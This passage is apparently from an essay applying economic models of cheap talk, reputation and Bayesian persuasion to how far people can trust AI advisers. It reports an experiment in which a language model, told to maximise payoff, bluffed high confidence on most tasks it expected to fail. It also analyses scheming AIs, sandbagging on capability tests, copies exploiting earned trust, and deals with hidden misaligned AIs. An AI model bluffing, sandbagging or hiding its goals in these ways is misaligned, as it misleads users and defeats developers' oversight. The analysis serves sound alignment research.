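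Their simplest example has two possible states and an expert that doesn't know its own ability. Applied to the treatments, suppose the expert's reading of the evidence is right 75 percent of the time on average, and more often if it is able. It looks best if its recommendation turns out to be right, so it names whichever treatment it thinks more likely to be right. If the patient starts out 70 percent sure of A, and the evidence points to B, the probability of A falls to

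(0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.44

and the expert says "B". If she starts out 80 percent sure, the same evidence lowers the probability of A only to 0.57, so the expert says "A" whatever it has seen. No information can then pass in equilibrium. A patient who would accept A's side effects only if she were at least 60 percent sure of it would have wanted to hear about that evidence.

This is pandering, even though the expert has no wish to please. It is strongest when the listener has a firm opinion, which is also when contrary evidence would surprise her most. In general, honest reporting is possible in this example only if the listener's confidence in the likelier state is no higher than the expert's average accuracy.

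When evidence varies in strength, the expert won't be fully honest even without a strong prior. In one standard case, if the listener took every report at face value, the expert would shade its estimate towards what she expected, because an extreme estimate is more likely to look like the product of bad information. Because the listener allows for this, the expert can communicate only coarsely. In one equilibrium, it says whether its information lies above or below the prior average. In a related model, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999) found that the expert can credibly convey the direction of what it knows but not the strength, which patients often need to know.

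Experts that know their own ability do somewhat better. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, such an expert can always convey some information but may be tempted to exaggerate, because able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Adding rivals that also want to look able does not change any expert's incentives, provided the experts' information is independent given the state.

### The Confidence Game

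An AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task has two reputations to manage, one for honesty and one for ability. Arghal and colleagues model both in a two-round game. The user earns 1 if the task is completed. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 whether or not it succeeds, so she should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent. That chance is 85 percent for an easy task and 15 percent for a hard one, and able agents get easy tasks more often. The agent knows which kind of task it has and reports high or low confidence.

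Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, because a strategic agent could pass off a failed bluff as bad luck. How much the agent bluffs in round 1 depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. (This assumes that the user delegates after a high report and not after a low one.)

- If she would go on trusting it after a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every task, however much it values the future.
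- If a failure would cost it her trust but a success would not, it bluffs on every hard task when it weights the current fee at more than 85 percent of the next one. A bluff on a hard task fails 85 percent of the time, so this is where the fee it gains now outweighs the fee it expects to lose. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks.
- If even a success after a high report would leave her distrustful, it bluffs on every hard task when the current fee matters more to it than the next, and otherwise on some.

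A good reputation therefore encourages an agent to bluff. Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that the agent is honest and 70 percent sure that it is able, and knows that strategic agents always claim high confidence. After a confident failure, she is still 67 percent sure that it is honest, and she keeps delegating. If she starts at 70 percent on both, her confidence in its honesty falls to 34 percent and she stops. Below the 85 percent threshold, making the agent more patient changes how often the user forgives a failure but doesn't make it bluff less.

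Strategic agents can also under-report on easy tasks, but only in the unusual case where the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report easy tasks as easy, which makes a high report a better sign, so this case can arise only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. Even then, a strategic agent that under-reports on easy tasks also over-reports on some hard ones.

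Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be a misjudgement. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the future, it claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also claimed high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks.

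Where the theory predicts that the model will bluff on every hard task in equilibrium, it bluffed on only 72 percent of them. It usually chose the report that it expected to bring the higher payoff, but it misjudged how the user would respond. It estimated a 68 percent chance that she would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to, and it treated a secure reputation as if one failure could destroy it.

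In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 inside it. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

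Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took every report in the first experiment at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 percent arises because the same high report covers both easy and hard tasks, so the reports carry less information. No user could recover this part, which is about 48 percent of the possible gains. A user who knew exactly how the agent reported could recover only the other 20 percent or so. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do better with an agent than without one only if more than 64 percent of agents were able.

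The experiment is good evidence that a language model will give up credibility for payment when its goal is to maximise its payoff. It is weak evidence about how often models have that goal, because the prompt described this model as strategic and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment also covers only one model and uses formulas instead of people as users. The simulated user never delegates just to learn about the agent. A real user could try the agent on a few tasks where failure would do little harm, which would make it harder for the agent to avoid being seen to fail.

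### When nobody sees the outcome

Every mechanism so far works only if the person advised later learns whether the advice was right. If she never does, lying doesn't damage an enemy's reputation, so the enemy has no reason to wait for the large stake before lying. The patient in the three-round example then expects 9.6, and her α is still 0.8 at the end. If A and B are right equally often, α would stay at 0.8 even after a thousand answers, because an adviser that always names the wrong treatment says "A" as often as an honest one does.

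Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) prove a related result in *Bayesian Doublespeak* for repeated messages about a single fact. A sender receives a series of noisy signals about a state that is either 0 or 1, and sends a message after each signal. The receivers know how accurate the signals are but not what the sender wants, and they act only after infinitely many messages. Even then they may not learn the truth, because a misaligned sender can choose messages that an honest one would have sent if the state had been different, which Cheng and Hsiaw call doublespeak.

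Suppose the signals are right 75 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the messages say "1". An honest sender would produce this pattern if the state were 1. So would an opposed sender that reversed every signal, if the state were 0. A receiver who began with probability α that the sender was honest and ω that the state was 1 ends with

P(state is 1) = αω / [αω + (1 − α)(1 − ω)]

In this case, that is also the final probability that the sender is honest. With α at 0.8 and ω at 0.5, both probabilities are 0.8, so even endless messages leave the receiver unsure. With ω at 0.1, both are about 0.31. This receiver rejects what the messages indicate and loses most of their trust in the sender, even if the sender was always honest. Receivers who start from different beliefs can therefore keep disagreeing forever, even though they all reason correctly from the same messages.

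A sender that always wants the receivers to choose 1 instead ignores its signals and says "1" at random 75 percent of the time, the same rate as an honest sender when the state is 1. With α at 0.8 and ω at 0.5, receivers who see that rate are 83 percent sure that the state is 1. If only 25 percent of the messages say "1", they can be certain that the sender is honest and the state is 0. As in the think-tank example, receivers learn most from advice that goes against the suspected motive.

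Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to learn the state before they act, but doublespeak persists because only some receivers pay in equilibrium. A sender that cares directly about being thought good may stop reversing its signals, but for some types of sender the only remaining equilibrium is babbling. They add that a policy maker who cannot tell what the sender wants may do best to allow only one message, or none, since endless messages can make receivers more confident in a falsehood. This is a reason not to ask an AI model the same uncheckable question repeatedly and treat its consistency as evidence.

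### Whose reputation it is

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, defines a reputation as other players' belief about the type of a long-run player. In the simplest models, one long-run player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The long-run player's type is usually fixed, as in the Confidence Game. An AI system fits these assumptions less well because a developer can run many copies of it, retrain it or replace it.

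If a million patients consult copies of the same model and share what happened to them, they can learn its average accuracy far faster than one patient could. But the average can hide rare lies. A model that makes honest mistakes 20 percent of the time would make about 200,000 of them in a million answers, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 400 either way. The model could also deliberately mislead 300 chosen patients, and the total would not reveal it. To detect such lies, patients would have to compare cases where lying is more likely, such as those in which the model's maker had most to gain.

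Whether copies also share a motive to protect the record depends on their goals. If each copy's goals concern only the conversation it is in, that conversation is its last round, and reputation gives it no reason to be honest. If all the copies have goals about the same future outcome, they can act as one long-run player. They can also wait, as Sobel's enemy does, and exploit the trust they have earned together when the stakes are high enough.

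Retraining makes an adviser's past record weaker evidence about the current model. Suppose a user is 98 percent sure that the current version of a model is aligned, and thinks there is a one in four chance that an update is equivalent to a fresh draw with α = 0.8. After the update, α should be 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.94. She then no longer has reason to follow the model's advice on a decision that needs 95 percent confidence. The update makes no difference to a decision that needs 99 percent, because her confidence was already too low. Planned replacement also weakens the adviser's incentives, since a model that expects to be retired next month and doesn't care about its successor has little reason to preserve its credibility.

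The developer is a better candidate for the long-run player. A company outlasts its models, sells each new version partly on the record of the old ones, and can test a model before release. If it loses customers when its models mislead them, it has a reason to find and correct the fault. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which fits this account, though the company may have had other reasons.

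But concern for its reputation leads a developer to correct only the behavior it can detect and control. A model whose aims differ from its developer's is not deterred by the developer's losses unless it expects to be caught and retrained. To protect its brand, the developer may also train a model to avoid answers that look biased, a motive Morris describes, or to agree with what most users already believe, a motive Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. And the developer may face a large final stake of its own, for instance if it is close to bankruptcy and expects to have few future customers to lose.

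When nobody can ever check the answer to a question, customers have no bad outcomes to hold against the company. A family asking whether to prolong a life without awareness could still judge the company by its record on other questions, if honesty on those is evidence of honesty on this one. They could also ask how the company trained the model to answer, which an outsider might be able to verify.

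## The view that commitment makes advice informative

If outsiders can verify how a model answers, the company that built it can commit to a rule for answering before anyone asks a question, which an ordinary cheap-talk adviser can't do. Economists model this as Bayesian persuasion. A committed adviser's messages can carry information even if it always wants the listener to take the same action and has no reputation to protect. But the listener may not gain, because the adviser picks the rule that suits it best.

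### The prosecutor and the judge

In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. She gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts only if she is at least 50 percent sure of guilt. If the prosecutor could only make claims, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

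Instead, the prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires a full report of the result. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. After a result of "guilty", the judge's probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

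which is just enough for her to convict.

| What the prosecutor provides | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 0% | 70% |
| The investigation that is best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |
| A perfectly accurate investigation | 30% | 100% |

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60 percent of all defendants. Her beliefs change every time, but she is right no more often than if she had ignored the investigation. A result of "innocent" makes her certain of a verdict she would have given anyway. A result of "guilty" leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could have designed the investigation to implicate a few more innocent people.

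Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule requires only that the listener's possible posteriors average out to her prior. Here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They plot the adviser's payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the most the adviser can get. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability of guilt rises from 0 to 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

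In the dose example with a bias of 0.12, by contrast, vague messages raise the adviser's expected loss as much as the patient's. An adviser that could commit would therefore choose to report the exact dose, which it cannot credibly do under cheap talk. Commitment lowers the patient's expected loss from 0.035 to 0 and the adviser's from about 0.050 to 0.014.

So commitment can be worth nothing or everything to the listener, depending on the conflict of interest. It usually matters to the adviser. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that, when there are many states, commitment has no value to the adviser in about a quarter of the possible combinations of preferences if the listener has two actions, and in about 1 in 27 if the listener has three.

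Commitment can even hurt the listener if the adviser can prove what it says. Without commitment, a patient can infer the truth from a missing proof, as in the treatment example. An adviser that can commit to what it will find out prevents this inference by arranging to gather imprecise evidence, as the prosecutor does. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the prediction that commitment has opposite effects depending on whether messages are verifiable. Their laboratory subjects responded in the predicted directions, though not all by the predicted amounts.

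### How much one misaligned adviser leaves the listener

Yachbes and Tardos extend the prosecutor's problem to many questions at once. A listener answers n yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct answer. An AI knows all the answers and wants her to say "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. It commits to a rule for sending messages, and she knows the rule. Let R₀ be the score she expects from her prior alone, and R her expected score under a rule that is best for the AI (if several are equally good for the AI, the one that is best for her). Then

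R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2

Advice can therefore remove at most half of the errors she would make alone. Since she can get at least half the questions right by guessing, R is never more than 1.5 times R₀.

The proof has two steps.

1. On each question, the listener's point for a correct answer and the AI's point for a "yes" add up to at most 2 if the true answer is yes, and at most 1 if it is no. Their expected total is therefore at most n plus the expected number of true yeses, so a high score for the AI leaves less for her.
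2. The AI can always secure a fairly high score. It draws a second, imaginary set of answers from the prior and announces both sets without saying which is real. She finds them equally likely, so she is willing to say "yes" wherever either set does. Any rule that is best for the AI must do at least as well as this one, and the limit on the total then gives the bound.

The prosecutor's case involves only one question. The judge's 0.7 and the prosecutor's 0.6 add up to 1.3, the maximum in step 1.

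If the answers are independent, the listener gains nothing, because the AI can use the prosecutor's method on each question separately. She gains very little if they are nearly independent. Correlation helps her because a message about one question also changes her beliefs about others, so the AI cannot always keep every doubtful answer at exactly 50 percent. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-question example in which her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9. One of the messages leaves her certain of four answers and at even odds on the other two.

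An aligned adviser would give her all 6 points. The bound is the most she can hope for, and she is guaranteed only R₀. The bound applies only to an AI that wants "yes" regardless of the truth, which is a harsher assumption than the bias in the dose example. When a patient asks a drug company's model about a list of unrelated products, all of which the company wants to sell her, even a perfectly enforced rule is useless to her if the company wrote it purely to maximise sales. She needs some say over the rule, or a choice between committed advisers with different aims.

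### What could commit an AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings in which commitment is realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. Schools adopt grading policies, and software makers offer trial versions. In each case someone fixes the procedure before the facts are known, and others can find out whether it was followed.

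Fixed weights come closest to commitment when a developer publishes them, because the developer cannot alter copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone can run such a model on thousands of cases with known answers and estimate how its messages vary with the truth. A developer can more easily change a model that runs only on its own servers, by retraining it or giving it instructions that users never see. Even with frozen weights, tests show how messages depend on the truth only for questions like those tested.

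When a developer publishes a specification of how its model should answer, users learn what rule the company intends. But training may produce a different rule, as OpenAI found with its flattering update to GPT-4o. The specification is also cheap talk unless a court, a regulator or a contract penalises departures from it.

An outside audit could work like a registered clinical trial. The auditor would choose the questions in advance, test the same version that users get, and publish the results whatever they were. On a question like the family's, about prolonging a life without awareness, the auditor could not grade the answers as right or wrong, but it could check whether the developer had rewarded one answer in training, or whether the model's answer changed with the interests of whoever was paying for it.

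A public record of accuracy can sometimes replace a formal commitment. *Persuasion for the long run* models a long-lived adviser that faces a series of short-lived listeners. If the listeners see only coarse summary statistics, such as an overall accuracy score, the record can support any equilibrium that the adviser prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion, without any loss of efficiency. A complete record works less well because listeners often have to punish the adviser inefficiently, even when they monitor its accuracy perfectly. Both kinds of record work only if someone eventually learns the truth.

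### Departures that nobody can see

Outsiders can often count an adviser's messages but not check each one against the truth. For example, a university publishes how many A grades it gives, but not whether the right students got them. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) call a rule credible if the adviser cannot gain by secretly changing which states lead to which messages while sending each message as often as before.

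Lin and Liu compare a car dealer with a school. In both cases 30 percent of the items are good, and the listener buys or hires only if she is at least 50 percent sure of quality. With full commitment, both advisers would copy the prosecutor and pass all the good items and 3/7 of the bad ones, which is 60 percent of the total. The dealer gets 2 for any car sold, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one, so this rule earns the dealer an average of 1.2 per car. But the dealer could still pass 60 percent and earn 1.5 by failing all the good cars and replacing them with an equal number of additional bad ones. The buyer anticipates this and buys nothing, and Lin and Liu prove that no other informative rule could have persuaded her either.

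The school gets 2 when an employer hires a good student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. It keeps to the rule because doing so yields 0.9 per student, while the same swap would yield only 0.6. The dealer would rather sell the bad cars, but the school, like the employer, gains more from hiring when the student is good.

Suppose a medical model recommends treatment A to 60 percent of patients, and regulators can see that percentage but not which patients needed A. If the maker of A earns more from patients A fails to cure, because they keep buying it, the maker gains by swapping recommendations so that the wrong patients get A, which leaves the percentage unchanged. If cured patients bring in new customers, the rule of recommending A to the patients who need it is credible. If the maker earns the same from every patient, it has no reason to swap, so Lin and Liu count every rule as credible.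 That last case is as fragile as other equilibria that rest on an indifferent adviser, because a small gain from treating the wrong patients would break it. Auditors who want a dependable commitment need to sample individual cases.

A developer could also run many evaluations of its model and publish only the one it likes best. The published result can still be informative. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models an adviser who repeats an experiment and discloses a single outcome to a listener who takes this selection into account. For some experiments, the listener ends up with the same beliefs as under full commitment.

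### Commitment that holds only some of the time

An audited rule may not govern a particular answer, for instance because the company has quietly changed the model since the audit. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this by assuming that the adviser's announced rule produces the message with probability χ. Otherwise the adviser sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The listener can't tell which process produced the message. This differs from doubt about the adviser's alignment, because the adviser has the same motive in both cases.

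In the prosecutor's case, moderate doubt leaves the conviction rate at 60 percent. The prosecutor always reports "guilty" when free to interfere, but can make up for this by announcing a stricter investigation, which keeps the total share of innocent defendants reported as guilty at 3/7. This works as long as χ is at least 4/7. Below that, even a perfectly accurate official investigation cannot make the judge 50 percent sure of guilt, and convictions drop to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever an adviser can benefit from persuasion, a tiny loss of credibility causes a sudden drop like this at some prior and some level of credibility.

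Doubt can also help the listener. In their main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns it 3/4 or loses it 1/4. The leader cares only about the amount invested, which is 2 for a large investment, 1 for a small one and 0 for none.

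| Chance that the bank is independent | Report the leader commissions | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three times in four | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Always right | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Just below 2/3 | Nothing useful | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the firm trusts the bank completely, the leader can rely on a vague report, and the firm earns only what it would have earned without one. When the firm suspects interference, the leader has to promise complete accuracy to get a large investment. A developer whose users only partly trust its audits might similarly have to adopt a stricter standard than one whose users trust them fully. This benefit disappears if trust falls a little further, though, and nobody can measure χ well enough to aim for the right level.

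*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) also allows the adviser's preferences to depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues' summary of the results, a higher chance of commitment never hurts the adviser, and in the standard dose example both sides strictly gain when the chance rises from zero to some positive level.

### Costs of lying in place of commitment

An adviser that is worse off when it lies may tell the truth without any announced rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite a 2009 model by the economist Navin Kartik in which the adviser loses utility when its reports are far from the truth. An AI could be deterred from lying by an aversion to false statements that it acquired in training, or by a legal penalty for its developer.

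The treatment example shows how much the adviser must lose by lying for its advice to be fully reliable. Suppose the patient is 30 percent sure that A is the right treatment, and the adviser gets 1 if she takes A but loses c if it names the wrong treatment. If c is above 1, the adviser never gains by lying, so she can believe every recommendation and always chooses the right treatment. If c is below 1, the adviser would lie to a patient who always believed it. In equilibrium, it falsely recommends A in 3/7 of the cases where B is right, which makes her indifferent between the treatments when it recommends A. She follows a recommendation of A with probability c, which makes the adviser indifferent between lying and telling the truth when B is right.

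A small aversion to lying therefore removes the babbling equilibrium. If the patient ignored the adviser, lying would gain it nothing, so it would tell the truth, and then she ought to listen. But the adviser lies exactly as often as the prosecutor's investigation misleads the judge, and the patient is still right only 70 percent of the time. In this example, a mild aversion to lying doesn't benefit her, even though it makes the messages informative. She gets the whole benefit at once when the aversion outweighs the adviser's stake. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) gives conditions under which message costs can replace commitment, with the adviser bearing these costs to sustain the beliefs it wants.

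A legal penalty works only if a court can establish that a statement was false. Once an AI has been trained to be averse to lying, the aversion doesn't require outside proof, because it depends only on the AI recognising that it would be lying. But during training, someone has to recognise lies in order to penalise them.

### Promises made to the AI

People can also make commitments, as when a developer promises to reward an AI for revealing that its goals differ from those the developer intended. *Making deals with early schemers* argues for such offers with a story about a schemer, an AI that hides its misalignment while pursuing its own goals. The schemer goes undetected and never attempts a takeover, but a more capable successor later takes control. If the developers had offered to reward the first AI for confessing, its confession might have warned them about the second.

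The AI has to believe the promise, though. A LessWrong post from November 2025, *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, explains why it might not. In the post's example, an employee of an AI company proposes giving a model shares in the company, payable in ten years if a panel of judges finds that it behaved well. A colleague asks why they should hand over the shares when the company controls everything the model sees.

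1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI cannot tell apart from it. The company could forge contracts, or train the AI on invented documents about past payments.
2. The AI therefore behaves the same way under both offers.
3. The deceptive offer costs less.
4. A rational developer therefore prefers the deceptive offer.

An AI that can follow this reasoning and thinks its developer is rational will expect not to be paid. It then behaves no better than it would have without an offer, so deception fails too. This is the sceptics' argument about cheap talk with the roles reversed, since the developer wants the AI to believe it will be paid whether or not the developer plans to pay.

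Commenters on the post disputed three of the premises. One disputed the first by arguing that convincing forgeries are very hard to make, and cited a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became suspicious of a scenario partly because of the word "the" in an instruction about reading emails. Another disputed the third, arguing that deceiving the AI may be worse for the company than honesty, because the AI could ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from a broker whose writing style it knows, and could quietly sabotage its work if it caught the company lying. This commenter also disputed the fourth premise, because later AIs may find out how the company treated earlier ones. A third commenter added that a company can build a record of keeping its word, but worried that this would not help much if the early deals were small and the relationship ended soon after the stakes became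 large, which is the same weakness the enemy exploits in Sobel's model.

The objections to the first premise depend on the AI being better at detecting lies than the company is at telling them, but a company that can rerun the conversation many times has a large advantage. The objections to the fourth are stronger because they concern what the company stands to gain. If a confession is worth 100 to the company and the reward costs 10, the company gains 90 if it can bind itself to giving the reward and nothing if nobody believes it. It should therefore want to face a penalty for deception.

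Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three commitments a company could make to AIs. It could refuse ever to deceive them about deals, even in experiments. It could choose a string of text, always be honest when that string is present, and block outsiders from using it. It could also promise to compensate any AI that suffers from having helped. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for a company. Staff would log every use of such strings, called "honesty tags", a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter, and the company would protect whistleblowers. The company would also include records of its own violations in the data it trains models on.

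Under such a policy, the company would have to fake more to deceive the AI, and more people might expose it. Forethought concedes that the company could still control the evidence, but thinks advanced models may be able to tell real internet discussions from invented ones. No law forbids defrauding an AI, and the draft contains only a statement of intent on compensation.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* replies that credibility need not be complete, since a generous offer can partly make up for doubt. If keeping its secret is worth 10 to an AI, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of being paid, it should accept any reward above 50. The post favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as immediate payment for evidence that people can check at once. An AI might point out where its copies had sabotaged safety research. The evidence needs to be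 checkable because, if an AI could earn the reward just by claiming to be misaligned, every AI that wanted the reward would make that claim. A quick exchange also avoids most of the opposite worry, raised in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* from If Anyone Builds It, that a misaligned AI would break its side of a bargain once it was powerful enough.

Deals also face obstacles other than credibility. The taxonomy gives a less than 80 percent chance that there is a large and clearly recognisable range of deals both sides would accept, partly because the people negotiating may be unable or unwilling to give the AI what it wants.

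### Rewards that can make an AI report honestly

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what a developer with the power to commit can learn from an AI whose preferences it doesn't know. The developer fixes a schedule of rewards, such as reinforcement in training or permission to take certain actions. The AI can respond to these rewards without trusting a promise about the distant future, because repeated training can select for rewarded behaviour even in a system that doesn't understand the schedule.

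If the developer will later observe the truth, it can score the AI's reports. Suppose the AI states a probability r that A is right and receives a reward of K × [1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if A is right and 0 if not. If the AI's real belief is p, reporting r instead lowers its expected reward by K(p − r)², so it reports p if its report affects nothing else it cares about. Bergemann and colleagues find that, with unrestricted rewards, this kind of scoring can elicit everything the AI believes about the state, but not its preferences or abilities.

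However, the rewards may have to be very large. Suppose the patient takes A whenever the reported probability is at least 50 percent, and the AI gains 1 when she does. An AI that believes the probability is 30 percent will report this truthfully only if K is above 25, and one that believes it is 45 percent only if K is above 400.

If nobody will ever observe the truth, rewards can depend only on what the AI recommends. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can support honest behaviour only if the AI could not raise its total payoff by reassigning the honest actions among the situations it might observe. This condition is closely related to Lin and Liu's test for undetectable swaps. With two treatments and a patient who follows the advice, the AI's total payoff across states from the right treatments must be at least as high as its total from the wrong ones.

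| What the AI wants her to take | Total from right treatments | Total from wrong treatments | Can rewards for recommendations alone support honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right treatment | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Treatment A, right or wrong | 1 | 1 | Yes, but only just |
| The wrong treatment | 0 | 2 | No |

The adviser in the middle row is useless under cheap talk, but if the developer pays it exactly 1 for recommending B, the payment cancels its stake in A. It then has no reason to lie, even on a question that nobody can ever check. This works only if the developer knows the stake. If the stake could be either 1 or 2, a payment of 1 leaves an AI with the larger stake always recommending A, and a payment of 2 makes an AI with the smaller stake always recommend B. Asking the AI for its stake first doesn't help, because no menu of payments gives both kinds of AI a reason to report their stakes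 truthfully and then advise honestly.

Partial alignment can solve this problem. If the AI also gains d when the patient gets the right treatment, it advises honestly whenever the payment is within d of its stake. A payment of 1.5 then makes both kinds of AI honest if d is at least 0.5. Partial alignment is therefore more valuable when the developer can pay for honest advice, because the developer can set a payment that works without knowing exactly what else the AI wants.

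Developers also need honest reports about what an AI can do, but an AI may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, to get looser restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Their model resembles the dose example, and the AI again has a bias b, but here the AI acts for itself and the developer caps its actions based on its test results. If the developer knew everything, it would set the cap at 1 − b or the AI's highest possible action, whichever was lower.

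Suppose a weaker AI can take actions up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.4, while a stronger one can go up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger AI gains nothing by pretending to be weak, and the weaker one cannot pretend to be strong, so the developer does as well with the test as if it knew each AI's ability and bias. If instead the weaker AI can go up to 0.8 with a bias of 0.1, and the stronger one up to 1 with a bias of 0.4, the ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.6. The stronger AI would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability in this way, the developer does no better with the test than by setting one cap for every AI.

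## The view that competing advisers reveal what one adviser would hide

A patient who cannot hold one adviser to an honest rule can ask a second. If the two know the same facts but want different things, each may have a reason to expose what the other distorts. Economists have proved several versions of this idea, and Collina and colleagues apply it to a market of AI models. These results don't require any single adviser to be aligned, but they do require the advisers to differ in the right way.

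### Opposite biases on one question

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two experts who know the state exactly and speak in turn, publicly, to a listener who knows their biases. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the listener does no better consulting both than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, she gains by consulting both, unless both are extremists.

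Two advisers who both want a higher dose are poor checks on each other, because the second welcomes a small exaggeration by the first. Krishna and Morgan work out an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. In one equilibrium, the patient learns which of four intervals contains the best dose, with boundaries at about 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339, and her expected loss is 0.025. If she consulted only the adviser with the smaller bias, she could still learn which of four intervals contains the best dose, but with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and her expected loss would be only 0.008.

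Now suppose the first adviser wants 0.25 more than the best dose and the second wants 0.25 less. Neither could say anything credible alone. Together they can, for instance with these rules:

1. The first adviser names the best dose if it is above 0.5, and otherwise says "low".
2. The second adviser either confirms the named dose or proposes one that is at least 0.5 lower.
3. The patient takes the confirmed or proposed dose. After "low", she takes 0.25.

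Suppose the best dose is 0.6 and the second adviser would like 0.35. If the first adviser reports 0.6, the second has no reason to object, because 0.6 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.35. If the first adviser claims 0.9 instead, the second can propose 0.35. Exaggerating would therefore lower the dose from 0.6 to 0.35, so the first adviser tells the truth. The patient learns every best dose above 0.5 exactly, and her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.010.

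The method fails for best doses below 0.5 because the second adviser cannot propose a dose 0.5 lower. It also requires the patient to be ready to act on an objection that never happens in equilibrium, even though she has never seen whether such objections are true.

Krishna and Morgan prove that the experts never reveal every state if each speaks only once. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that experts with opposite biases may reveal every state in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

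The example of the two treatments shows why extremists are useless. Suppose one adviser always tries to make the patient as likely as possible to take A, and the other always tries to make her as likely as possible to take B. Their contest is the same whichever treatment is right, so however she responds to their messages, she takes A with the same probability in either case. She is therefore right half the time, as she would be without advice.

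### Different biases on two questions

A listener can learn more from competing advisers when the decision has several parts. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) summarises Battaglini's 2002 proof that biased experts can reveal everything if they are perfectly informed and the policy has more than one dimension.

Suppose the patient must choose both the dose and the length of a treatment. One adviser wants a dose 0.2 too high but agrees with her about the length. The other wants the treatment to last too long but agrees with her about the dose. She can ask the first adviser only about the length and the second only about the dose.

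The patient can also get honest advice when the advisers' biases overlap. Suppose the second adviser wants both the dose and the length to be 0.2 too high. The patient asks the first adviser for the sum of the best dose and the best length, and the second for the best dose. She subtracts the dose from the sum to get the length. If the second adviser exaggerates the dose, the treatment gets shorter by the same amount. That adviser wants both numbers raised equally, so it gains nothing. If the first adviser exaggerates the sum, the treatment only gets longer, which the first adviser doesn't want.

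With quadratic losses like those in the dose example, the patient can always find such a pair of questions unless the two biases lie along the same line, as they do when they are exactly opposite. She also has to know both biases, and each adviser has to expect the other's answer to be accurate.

When advisers have imperfect information, adding one can make another dishonest. In Migrow and colleagues' model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the leader and each adviser receive a yes-or-no signal, which is "yes" with a probability equal to the state. An adviser is honest if twice its bias is no more than the distance its message moves the leader's decision. If all the signals are equally good, a single adviser moves the decision by 1/4 and is honest with a bias of up to 0.125. With a second honest adviser, each message moves the decision by only 1/5, and the limit drops to 0.1. An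 adviser with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be honest as the only adviser but would stop being honest if a second honest adviser joined. Migrow and colleagues find that a leader should sometimes drop a loyal adviser to keep a better-informed one honest.

### Biases that average out

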